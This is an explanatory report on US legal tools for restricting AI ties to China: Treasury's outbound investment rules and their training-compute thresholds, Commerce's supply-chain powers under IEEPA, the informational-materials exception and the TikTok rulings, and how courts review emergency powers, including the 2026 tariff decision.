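| Designed for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, but not caught by the ban | Reportable |
| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or controlling robots | Reportable |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations | Reportable |
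| None of these | Outside the AI rules |

An investment that meets any one of the tests for a ban is banned, even if it would otherwise only have to be reported. A reportable investment is also banned if the company is on certain government blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List for export controls. The biological threshold is lower, presumably because a fairly small model trained on genetic data could help someone design a pathogen. Under Biden's interim test, AI training by foreign customers on American clouds would have had to be reported at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the general threshold for the investment ban.

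"Developing" a system includes substantially modifying someone else's. A company that only adapts another company's model for its own internal, non-commercial use does not count as a developer, unless it uses the model for one of the more sensitive purposes, such as surveillance.

### One fund, two models

Suppose a venture fund in California wants to pay $20 million for 10 percent of a private start-up in Shanghai. The start-up makes a general-purpose chatbot, plans none of the listed uses and isn't on a blacklist, so only the training compute matters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data.

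If the model has 30 billion parameters and the start-up trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. This is between 10²³ and 10²⁵, so the fund can invest but must report the deal to the Treasury within 30 days of completing it. The report must give the price, the business reason for the deal, the stake and any board seats, who owns and runs the start-up, and what the start-up's technology is for. A senior officer certifies the report, and the fund keeps its records for ten years. The Treasury may send nothing back except an electronic receipt.

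If the start-up trained its 300-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the training took 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. At that level, the fund may not invest unless the Treasury grants a national-interest exemption.

A start-up could cross the threshold between funding rounds. The ban applies only to new acquisitions, so a fund could keep the shares it bought before then but could not buy more. Convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, are riskier because the Treasury treats buying a note and converting it as separate transactions. A fund could lawfully buy a note and later be barred from converting it.

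### What an investor must find out

Investors have to decide for themselves which category a deal falls into. Their duties generally depend on what they know, but "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that a fact is true and having "reason to know" it. Investors who fail to make a reasonable and diligent inquiry can be treated as having known what they would have learned from one.

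The California fund would ask the start-up how large its model is and how it was trained, seek a contractual guarantee that the answers are true, and check them against public information and commercial databases. Evasive replies count as a warning sign. If the fund learns only after the deal that the rule covered it, the fund has 30 days to report the deal, even if the rule bans it. The Treasury can still find that the fund already knew when it made the deal.

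The law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) pointed out that the rule puts this burden on investors without letting them submit a deal for clearance or ask for an advisory opinion. This is difficult for investors when a start-up won't disclose its training compute or doesn't know how the Treasury would count it.

Violators face IEEPA's civil and criminal penalties. On a $20 million deal, the fund would risk a civil penalty of up to $40 million, twice the deal's value. The Treasury can also force an investor to sell what it acquired in a banned deal.

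Within months, the Treasury reportedly contacted Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, with questions after the firm led a $75 million funding round for the Chinese AI company Manus, according to Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025).

The first penalty concerned a much smaller deal. In April 2025 a Chinese fund owned by Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI and robots. The investment itself seems to have been legal, as the National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) observes, but Amidi did not report it and paid a $200,000 penalty, more than twice the amount invested. The government's announcement, *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security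 Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), does not identify the test that Noematrix met, but Legal 500's *Treasury’s First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) suggests it was the one for controlling robots. The current rule has no general minimum deal size that would have exempted the investment.

### From emergency order to statute

Donald Trump revoked Biden's general order on AI but kept the investment order. He ordered a review of it in a memorandum of February 21, 2025, called the America First Investment Policy. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the review was to "consider new or expanded restrictions" on investment in China, and the administration would also look at restricting particular investors such as university endowments. The memorandum changed no rules. In August 2025 Trump published a notice continuing the national emergency Biden had declared.

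In December 2024, Congress nearly enacted its own version of the investment limits as part of a spending bill. A year later, it passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of the annual defense act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The law firm Covington (2025) saw the COINS Act as reflecting a bipartisan consensus that these limits should rest on a statute and not on executive action alone.

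The COINS Act copied the emergency program's basic design of banned and reportable investments and placed it in the Defense Production Act. Congress might have passed something similar without Biden's order, but after years of disagreement about what a program should look like, it had a working one to adopt. The order also did not tie Congress's hands, since the new law goes further in several ways:

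- It adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries covered. Existing sanctions already block most investment in several of these, and the Treasury notes that Maduro's government no longer exists.
- It adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems (weapons and vehicles that travel at more than five times the speed of sound), and lets the Treasury add other technologies.
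- It covers companies under the "direction or control" of certain Chinese persons, even if Chinese owners hold less than half.
- It tells the Treasury to look for deals that investors failed to report.
- It separately authorizes IEEPA sanctions against certain companies with Chinese ties.

Congress also authorized $150 million a year for two years. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) compares this with about $45 million for CFIUS in fiscal year 2025.

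The program now has a much firmer legal basis because Congress has expressly told the Treasury to issue these rules. Under Biden's order alone, a president could have ended the program by ending the emergency or letting it lapse, and an investor could have argued that IEEPA was never meant for it. The statute's provisions last seven years and do not need to be renewed every August. The president still has a good deal of control, since Congress left the technical definitions to the Treasury.

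### The ban proposed in October 2026

The Treasury used that discretion on October 22, 2026, when it proposed a replacement rule. For AI it would abandon both the computing thresholds and the tests based on use. Americans could make no covered investment in a Chinese company that develops any AI system, however small or harmless, and the reportable category for AI would disappear. (Like the remote-access rule, the proposal calls AI "super intelligence".)

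The Treasury's explanation, quoted in Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), is that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". Developers now improve models in ways that training compute measures poorly, such as using synthetic data and new training methods after the first, largest stage. The Treasury also finds it harder to tell one use from another. Both points are sound, and the first is a serious problem for any AI law that sets its threshold at a fixed number of operations. But they do not show that a total ban is justified, since a company that makes a scheduling app poses little military risk by any benchmark.

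The definition of a developer would also widen to include a company that builds a commercial product on somebody else's model and so "enhances or extends" what the model can do. Holland & Knight expects the ban to reach most China-based companies with an AI-enabled product. The California fund could then not invest in either version of the Shanghai start-up, and Amidi's investment in Noematrix, which in 2025 only had to be reported, would be illegal.

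A new exception for deals of up to $50,000 would not apply to Chinese AI. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the rule would cover only deals above that sum. But Holland & Knight explains that the exception is limited to reportable deals, and no AI deals would be reportable. Publicly traded shares would stay exempt, so the burden would fall mainly on private and venture investors.

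The Treasury also added biotechnology, which Congress had not listed. The proposal leaves out the current rule's criminal penalties but keeps civil penalties and forced sales, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

The proposed rule is not yet in force. The public can comment until December 7, 2026, and the Treasury has specifically asked for alternatives to the flat ban on AI investments. The final rule is due by March 13, 2027. Until it takes effect, the 2024 rule and its computing thresholds still apply, according to the National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). The new rule would not apply to earlier deals.

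### Has it made a difference?

Public evidence is limited. The U.S. Treasury's October proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), gives a total of about 100 reports in the program's first 21 months. The reports came from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals, and covered chips as well as AI.

That number is a poor measure of whether the program works, because a fund files nothing if it gives up a banned deal or breaks the law without being caught. The Treasury could receive few reports because the rule deterred investors, because they had already lost interest in China, or because many of them don't comply. There seem to be no published figures on how much investment the rule has prevented, let alone on whether any Chinese AI company trained a weaker model as a result.

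According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents argued from the start that sanctions and export controls could deal with the risks. Supporters answer that China pushes foreign companies to hand over technology and skills to Chinese competitors, and that existing tools don't deal with this adequately. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities as surely as technology transfer can. The disagreement is partly about what American investors contribute. If they contribute mostly cash, a Chinese start-up can probably replace it and a ban achieves little, but experience and contacts may be harder to replace.

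Some American business groups supported the narrow design of the 2024 rule but worried that foreign competitors would take any market share Americans lost in China. Congress responded by telling the executive branch to encourage other countries to adopt similar limits. This would address the concern only if the countries with large investors agreed. The October proposal also drops much of the narrow design these groups had supported.

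Investors complained about having to guess whether a deal was banned, and the COINS Act provides for nonbinding guidance from the Treasury. Under the proposal, a person with a direct financial stake could ask about a planned deal, but only after putting its main terms in a binding document, and the Treasury could decline to answer. A flat ban would spare investors from guessing about training compute.

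Critics who want tighter limits object to the exemption for public markets. Some members of Congress say that portfolio investments also support Chinese companies in strategic industries, and the Congressional Research Service asks whether the exceptions for passive investors let American money help build technology with military uses. The Treasury replies that it targeted investments likely to bring both capital and the less tangible benefits, and wanted to avoid harming the wider economy. An index fund gives a Chinese company no introductions or management advice, but demand from American funds can still raise the company's share price and make raising money cheaper. Neither the 2024 rule nor the proposed one does much to prevent this.

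## Can an emergency order keep foreign AI products out of the United States?

An emergency order can keep out many products from China and a few other countries, but the government does not appear to have tried this on an AI model. Donald Trump declared an emergency over foreign technology in May 2019. The Commerce Department has since used that declaration to ban Russian antivirus software and Chinese software in cars. For AI, the main legal obstacle is IEEPA's informational-materials exception, which two federal judges relied on in 2020 to stop Trump from banning TikTok.

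### The emergency over foreign technology

In Executive Order 13873 (Federal Register, 2019), Trump found that foreign adversaries were exploiting weaknesses in information and communications technology, partly for industrial espionage, and that Americans made this easier by freely buying and using technology from companies those adversaries controlled. The order names no country or company, though most observers took it to be about Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. In May 2026, Trump renewed the national emergency he had declared in the order.

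The order covers buying, importing, transferring, installing, dealing in or using such technology. A transaction becomes illegal only once the commerce secretary, after consulting other agencies, determines that the technology comes from someone whom a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, and that the transaction poses one of three kinds of risk. These are an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophe for critical infrastructure or the digital economy, and any other "unacceptable risk" to national security or to Americans' safety. The third is broad enough to cover most worries about a Chinese AI model. Because the order covers use, the secretary could in principle forbid Americans to run software they already have.

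### What Commerce can review

Commerce's rules under the order are now Part 791 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. CustomsMobile's *§ 791.1*, a copy of the rules as they stood in February 2026, sets four conditions for a covered transaction:

- the person or property involved is subject to American jurisdiction
- a foreign country or national has an interest in the property "of any nature whatsoever", direct or indirect
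- some part of the transaction took place on or after January 19, 2021
- the technology belongs to a listed category, one of which is critical and emerging technologies, including AI

Under eCFR's *§ 791.2 Definitions*, technology includes cloud services and importing includes "electronic transmission", so downloading a model from a server in Hangzhou is an import.

The foreign adversaries are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The secretary can change the list without notice or public comment. The rules cover any company with its headquarters in China. A French company's model is currently outside them, unless a Chinese owner controls the company. The rules also cover any citizen of a listed country who is not also an American citizen or permanent resident, wherever that person lives. Read literally, they could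 apply to a model that a Chinese engineer on a work visa helped to design in San Francisco, though Commerce does not seem to have read them that way.

Suppose an American insurer downloads Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and runs it on its own servers. The insurer is under American jurisdiction, its use is recent, and AI is a listed category. The foreign interest condition is the least certain to be met. Alibaba presumably has an interest through its copyright and the license that comes with the download, but it receives no money or data from the insurer, and the insurer could argue that Alibaba retains nothing of substance.

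### From review to ban

Commerce can open a review itself or at another agency's request. If it finds an undue or unacceptable risk, it consults the other agencies and issues an initial determination proposing to prohibit the transaction, allow it, or allow it on conditions. The companies involved then have 30 days to respond. According to CustomsMobile, their written response can be up to 50 pages long, they can get up to 30 more days for good cause, and they can ask for a meeting, which Commerce may refuse.

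The final determination is due within 180 days of the initial one, though the secretary can decide alone that more time is necessary (CustomsMobile's *§ 791.109*). Commerce publishes its prohibitions, and anyone who violates them is subject to IEEPA's penalties. In late 2024, the department revised this procedure and, among other changes, dropped a condition that had limited some reviews to cases involving the sensitive data of more than a million Americans (the Federal Register's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, 2024).

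Commerce can also write a rule for a whole class of transactions. A rule usually takes longer than a determination, but it binds every seller, not just named companies and those who deal with them.

### Antivirus software and cars

Commerce made its first final determination in June 2024, five years after Trump's order, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It reasoned that the Russian government could compel Kaspersky to help it, and that antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects. Commerce banned new sales from July 20 and software updates from September 29. Customers could keep using the product at their own risk, although antivirus software soon loses most of its value without updates. Commerce exempted Kaspersky's training, consulting and threat reports when they were purely informational or educational, evidently because of IEEPA's exception. Kaspersky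 closed its American business that summer.

The connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 covers a whole class of products. It bans passenger cars whose software for outside communications or automated driving comes from companies with ties to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control also may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there. Since automated driving runs on AI, the Commerce Department has in effect already shut out one kind of Chinese AI product.

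A Senate committee approved a bill in July 2026 that would put a similar ban into statute, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee Advances Connected Vehicle Security Act* (2026). Commerce also planned more rules under the emergency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) lists telecommunications networks, drones and data centers as other areas where the bureau wanted to restrict Chinese access.

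### Has Commerce used the rules against Chinese AI models?

The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a determination or rule against a Chinese AI model or chatbot by early December 2026. In the summer of 2025 it circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models, but officials dropped them because some in the administration feared that so much regulation would slow American innovation (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, relaying a report by Axios). The White House also discussed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

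The idea came back in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that matched the best American ones in several areas. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and adapt them. Senior officials, including the treasury and commerce secretaries, considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. They backed off after protests from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which draws on New York Times reporting. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their models closed, would use a ban to lock in their market position.

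By November the administration was considering a much milder measure. Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. The requirement would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

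Existing restrictions concern the government's own purchases and devices. The Defense Department bars its staff and contractors from using models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and other agencies have blocked the models internally. In a July letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas asked for these limits to be extended to more Chinese models and to contractors across the whole government, but he did not ask for a ban on private use (Cotton 2026).

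Officials have also considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, the export-control blacklist. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes this as effectively cutting off American access without a license, which seems too strong because the list mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company. A listing would not by its terms stop an American from downloading the company's published weights, though it might still scare American businesses away.

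### The electricity grid order of August 2026

Trump's most recent emergency of this type concerns the grid. On August 26, 2026, he declared a new emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, the power stations and high-voltage lines that supply local networks. It replaces his similar order of May 2020, which Joe Biden first paused and then rescinded in 2021. (The law firm Wiley numbers the new order 14420, and the Federal Register's advance copy has 14421.)

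*Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026) closely follows the wording of the 2019 technology order. In it, Trump found that data centers, AI and new factories had made the country more dependent on reliable electricity, and so more exposed to an attack on the grid. As under the 2020 order, the energy secretary decides which equipment deals with covered foreign entities are too risky to allow. The equipment includes transformers, large batteries, backup generators and industrial control systems. Covered entities include those under the control or jurisdiction of governments subject to an American arms embargo, such as China's, and others the secretary adds.

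The new order expands on the 2020 order in two notable ways. It covers software, maintenance and remote access as well as hardware, as Wiley explains in *Trump Issues IEEPA Executive Order Addressing Risks of Foreign-Produced Bulk-Power Equipment* (2026). It also lets the secretary set conditions on equipment already installed, and order its removal after considering whether secure replacements are available. The secretary has until December 24 to publish any rules needed.

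The order could cover a Chinese AI program that helped run a power station, but it does not restrict AI models as such, so a chatbot would fall outside it. It matters more as a precedent, because a president could reuse most of its text, including the power over products already in use, for an emergency over foreign AI. That power would be useful against open-weight models, since thousands of Americans already have copies.

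### The informational-materials exception

Such an order and Commerce's rules must both stay within IEEPA. The law firm Hughes Hubbard wrote in *Commerce Updates ICTS Regulations with New App Controls* that these limits might make it hard for the department to act against TikTok and similar apps, because people arguably use them to send informational materials and personal messages.

Congress added the exception in 1988, after the Treasury had stopped shipments of books and magazines from countries under embargo. Howard Berman, a Democratic representative from California, sponsored it. The exception bars the president from restricting the flow of such materials even "indirectly", and it protects commercial materials too.

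The Treasury read the new text narrowly. When ABC wanted to pay Cuba for the right to broadcast the 1991 Pan American Games from Havana, the Treasury refused permission. A federal judge in New York upheld the refusal in 1990, accepting that the exception covered only physical objects. Congress responded in 1994 by amending the law to extend the exception to every format.

The Treasury's sanctions regulations still treat materials as exempt only if they were "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. Under this reading, an American may import a finished Iranian film but may not commission one. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted the Treasury's view when it upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, an engineer who had sold software for the chemical industry to Iranian companies.

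### TikTok and WeChat

On August 6, 2020, Trump signed two orders under the 2019 emergency. One prohibited transactions with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. The other prohibited transactions with Tencent that related to its messaging and payment app, WeChat. Both prohibitions were to take effect after 45 days, and the commerce secretary was to identify which transactions they covered.

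In September the secretary banned American app stores from offering either app or its updates. He also banned payments through WeChat within the United States and the hosting and network services that made the apps work. For TikTok, the hosting and network bans were to start only on November 12. Keeping either app on a phone would have remained legal, but the apps would gradually have stopped working.

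WeChat's users sued in San Francisco, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked that ban on September 19, relying on the First Amendment rather than IEEPA's exception. She found that many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for WeChat and that the government had offered little evidence that a complete ban was necessary. The government could have kept the app off its own devices, for example.

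TikTok sued in Washington, D.C. On September 27, hours before the app stores had to remove TikTok, Judge Carl Nichols blocked the removal requirement because it probably violated IEEPA. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not the videos. Nichols replied that the purpose and effect were to stop Americans from exchanging information, which IEEPA forbids even when done "indirectly." He also found that the ban probably violated the separate exception for personal communications. On December 7 he blocked the remaining restrictions on the same grounds, adding that the department had failed to consider obvious alternatives.

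Three people who earned money from their TikTok videos brought another case in Pennsylvania. Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked the restrictions on October 30, again under the informational-materials exception.

These were preliminary rulings by trial courts, and no appeals court decided whether Nichols and Beetlestone had read the exception correctly. Biden revoked both orders in June 2021 and told Commerce to assess foreign apps under the general rules instead. The department added criteria for those assessments in a final rule two years later (Federal Register 2023).

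Congress then passed a statute, signed by Biden in April 2024, that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose American distribution and hosting from January 19, 2025. The informational-materials exception did not apply, because it limits only the president's powers under IEEPA. The First Amendment still applied, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline, largely because of the data TikTok collects on Americans. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement until a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American service in January 2026.

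The 2024 statute also lets the president, without declaring an emergency, designate other apps that foreign adversaries control. It probably would not cover an ordinary chatbot, because it applies to apps on which users post content for other users to see.

### How the exception might apply to AI

No court has decided whether the exception protects a chatbot's answers, a model's weights or paid access to a model over the internet, and the arguments differ for each.

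If Commerce banned DeepSeek's chatbot app, users would argue that its answers are text arriving from abroad, and that Congress protected information in any format. The statute's examples include news wire feeds, whose stories do not exist yet when a newspaper subscribes. The government would answer that a chatbot writes each reply on request, so the reply is not "fully created and in existence" when the user asks for it. An appeals court accepted that argument in 2011, but it deferred to the Treasury's interpretation, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in this way. The government could also argue that Congress meant to protect human expression, but the text of the exception does not require a human author, and a ban on the app would be much like the ban Nichols blocked. The users probably have a slightly better case. They would have more trouble with the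 exception for personal communications, since no second person takes part in the conversation.

Downloadable weights avoid the timing problem, because Alibaba finishes a Qwen model before publishing it and an American who downloads the file receives the same thing as everybody else. The statute's examples include compact disks, which can hold software as well as music. But weights may not count as informational at all, since nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what they mean, and people use them to make a computer do something. In a January 2025 rule on transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, which rests on the same 2019 emergency, the Justice Department limited informational materials to "expressive" material and excluded technical and functional data. That position would help the government here, but the limit is not in the statute, and a court would owe it no deference.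 Researchers who study weights to find out how a model works could also argue that the file informs them.

The government's strongest case is against paid access, where a customer sends requests to a model on the Chinese company's computers and pays for the results. Payment alone does not remove the protection, because the exception covers commercial imports, such as a subscription to a foreign newspaper. But if an American bank pays to have a Chinese model sort its invoices or repair its software, the transaction looks more like outsourcing than publishing. Commerce could also cite the risk of sending bank records to China with each request, which does not depend on the content of the answers. The customer would cite Nichols, who refused to let the government avoid the exception by calling its target a service. But the service in that case was TikTok's carrying of other people's videos,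 which differs from doing a bank's work.

Commerce could more easily defend a ban limited to narrow uses, such as Chinese models in power stations or hospitals, where the danger comes from what the software controls. The Kaspersky and vehicle bans both fit this pattern. A ban on downloading any Chinese model for any purpose would be much easier to challenge.

Congress could settle some of this. In June 2026 Senators Tim Scott of South Carolina and Bill Hagerty of Tennessee introduced the *ICTS Supply Chain Security Act of 2026* (2026), which would move Commerce's supply-chain powers into ECRA for five years, so they would no longer depend on an emergency. The bill would keep a version of the informational-materials exception and add an exemption for open-source software meant for public use, according to the Senate Banking Committee's summary, *The ICTS Supply Chain Security Act* (2026).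 That exemption may not protect Qwen and Kimi, because the bill defines open-source software as software whose human-readable source code is available in full. Weights are not human-readable, and developers who publish them often withhold the training code and data.

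## How closely do courts examine a president's use of emergency powers?

Courts look closely at whether a statute permits a president's emergency measure, but they hardly examine whether an emergency exists. A company that sues over an IEEPA order can dispute the emergency itself, but judges have mostly declined to rule on that. It can also argue that the measure has too little to do with the threat the president declared, but judges have seldom struck one down for that reason. Judges do decide whether IEEPA permits that kind of measure. TikTok won on that ground in 2020, and so did the importers who defeated Trump's worldwide tariffs in February 2026, in the Supreme Court's most important ruling on IEEPA.

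### Whether an emergency exists

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025) describes lower courts deferring to the president. The federal appeals court for the western states said that judges owe "unique deference" to the executive's finding of an unusual and extraordinary threat. In a challenge to an emergency declared over foreigners' access to American goods and technology, a trial court said it could not question the president's "political decision". These statements reflect the political question doctrine, under which judges leave a dispute to the elected branches if the Constitution assigns it to them or if no workable legal standard exists for deciding it.

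A reasonable counterargument is that courts should review whether a threat is "unusual and extraordinary", as IEEPA requires. Courts interpret vaguer words all the time, and these words limit nothing if the president alone decides what they mean. The small businesses that challenged the tariffs argued that long-standing trade deficits could not be unusual, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump*. The Brennan Center told the appeals court that Trump's finding of an emergency was an obvious mistake. The Supreme Court did not rule on the point. A president who declared an emergency over AI would find it easier to defend that finding, because the most capable systems are new and trade deficits are decades old.

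### Whether the measure deals with the threat

A president may use IEEPA only to "deal with" the threat he has declared. The main older case on this requirement concerns a 10 percent surcharge that President Nixon put on many imports in 1971 because the country was struggling to keep the dollar convertible into gold. The surcharge lasted less than five months. An importer called Yoshida sued, and the government defended the surcharge under TWEA, IEEPA's predecessor.

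An appeals court upheld Nixon's surcharge in 1975. It said that courts would not normally review the declaration of an emergency but would "not hesitate" to review what the president did in response. Those actions had to "bear a reasonable relation" to the emergency. The surcharge easily met that test because it directly affected the flow of money out of the country.

Fifty years later, a court found that a president had failed a test of this kind. Trump had declared an emergency over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, then imposed tariffs on ordinary imports from all three countries to make their governments do more about the drugs. On May 28, 2025, the Court of International Trade, a specialist federal court in New York, held that these tariffs did not "deal with" the drug threat and that judges were competent to decide the question (International Economic Law and Policy Blog's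 *Initial thoughts on V.O.S. Selections v. U.S* (2025)). Taxing lawful goods does nothing directly about smuggled drugs, and the judges did not accept that pressure on a foreign government was enough. The John Locke Foundation's *Discussing Some Overlooked Aspects of Trump's Tariff Defeat* recounts the government's argument that no manageable standard existed for deciding the matter.

The higher courts struck down the tariffs for a different reason, so this part of the ruling binds no other court. If other judges adopted it, additional-steps orders would be the most vulnerable to challenge, because they use a previously declared emergency to justify a new measure. A president who banned a Chinese chatbot under the 2015 hacking emergency would need to show that the ban had some connection to hacking. An order that cut off imported chips merely to win concessions from the country that makes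 them would face the same objection as the drug tariffs.

### Deference in the 1980s

The Supreme Court first considered IEEPA in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). In January 1981 Jimmy Carter agreed to end American lawsuits against Iran and release Iranian assets he had frozen, in return for the hostages in Tehran. He canceled court orders that American creditors had won against those assets, and Ronald Reagan then suspended the creditors' lawsuits so that an international tribunal could hear their claims. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that said Iran owed it money, sued to block these measures.

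The Court upheld all three actions. IEEPA authorized canceling the orders and moving the assets, since it lets a president "nullify" rights in foreign property and compel its transfer. The justices held that IEEPA did not authorize suspending the lawsuits, but they allowed it because the statute's general "tenor" showed that Congress accepted broad executive action in such a crisis, and because Congress had long let presidents settle claims against foreign governments.

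In *Regan v. Wald* (1984), the Court voted 5–4 to uphold limits on what American travelers could spend in Cuba. Those limits rested on TWEA powers that Congress had preserved for existing embargoes, and the majority again deferred to the executive on foreign policy.

In 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder for a president to argue that *Dames & Moore* (1981) permits going somewhat beyond IEEPA's words. The Court called the decision "exceedingly narrow" and cited it against the government, as an example of the Court holding presidents to what IEEPA says.

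### The tariff case

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court reviewed tariffs that President Trump had imposed after declaring two national emergencies. He responded to drug trafficking with a 25 percent tariff on most goods from Canada and Mexico and a 10 percent tariff on most goods from China. He responded to "large and persistent" trade deficits with a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, and higher rates for dozens of them. He then changed the rates repeatedly. Less than a week after setting the deficit tariff on Chinese goods at 34 percent, he raised it to 84 percent, and a day later he raised it to 125 percent.

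Two small businesses sued in an ordinary federal court in Washington, and five others, together with 12 states, sued in the Court of International Trade. Both groups won. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the trade court, agreed by seven votes to four on August 29, 2025 that IEEPA did not authorize tariffs "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration". Four of the seven would have held that it authorizes no tariffs at all (Federal Circuit's *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025)).

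The Supreme Court took that further step on February 20, 2026, by six votes to three. (It dismissed the Washington case because only the trade court could hear it.) IEEPA lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that those words do not include a power to tax. He gave several reasons:

- The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, which uses words such as "duty" when it lets a president set tariffs, and normally adds limits on rate, duration or procedure.
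- Many statutes let agencies "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that included taxing it. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates trading in securities and cannot tax it.
- IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. If "regulate" included taxing, the law would be partly unconstitutional.
- No president before Trump had found a tariff power in IEEPA in nearly half a century.

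The government answered that a tariff is milder than a ban, which IEEPA plainly allows. Roberts replied that tariffs differ "in kind, not degree", because they raise money for the Treasury and none of the other powers listed in IEEPA does.

### How the justices divided

Six justices agreed on the result but split evenly over the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly if it gives the executive a power of great economic or political importance. The Court had used the doctrine to stop Biden from canceling $430 billion of student debt and from imposing a vaccine rule on 84 million workers.

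| Justices | Does IEEPA allow tariffs? | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, and Congress did not speak clearly |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Congress spoke clearly, and the doctrine has no place in foreign affairs |

Roberts thought the stakes were far higher than in the earlier cases. The government itself had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, and had said related trade agreements could be worth $15 trillion. He also refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, quoting a warning from the 1952 steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

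Elena Kagan reached the same result by reading the list of powers in IEEPA. The list has nine verbs, such as "prohibit", and 11 objects, such as "importation", which make 99 combinations. The other 98 raise no revenue, so she found it implausible that "regulate importation" did. Neil Gorsuch complained that Kagan and her colleagues had read equally broad statutes much more generously when Biden relied on them. Amy Coney Barrett, who joined Roberts, described the doctrine as reading words in context, which is close to Kagan's method.

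Brett Kavanaugh's dissent relied heavily on history. Nixon had imposed tariffs, a court had approved them under the same words in TWEA, and Congress had repeated those words in IEEPA two years later. Kavanaugh also thought the majority's reading made little practical sense, since it let a president block every import from China but not charge a $1 tariff on any of them. He argued that Congress usually means to give presidents room to act in foreign affairs, so judges should read such statutes as written, without requiring the special clarity that the major questions doctrine demands. Vladeck (2026), in *211. Making Sense of the Tariffs Ruling*, notes that all three dissenters had applied that doctrine to Biden's student debt plan, which also rested on a statute about wars and national emergencies. The criticism that they were inconsistent is fair, although student loans have much less to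 do with foreign relations than tariffs do.

### What the Court left alone

In its brief, the government defended both the emergency findings and the link between the drug tariffs and the drug threat (U.S. government (2025)), but the majority did not rule on either. The decision therefore left the two emergencies in place.

The majority also declined to set out the "metes and bounds" of the power to regulate imports. It did describe what the listed powers are for, giving "blocking imports" and "prohibiting transactions" as examples. Roberts cited past orders that blocked diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and prohibited dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Nobody had challenged a prohibition in this case, so these remarks are not a holding, but the majority expressed no doubt that such orders are lawful.

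### What the ruling implies for AI

Someone challenging a new AI order would probably argue that it deserved the same suspicion as the tariffs because it was the first of its kind and had enormous economic effects. In the tariff case, all six justices in the majority, including Kagan, counted it against Trump that no earlier president had used IEEPA in this way, but only three gave weight to the amount of money involved.

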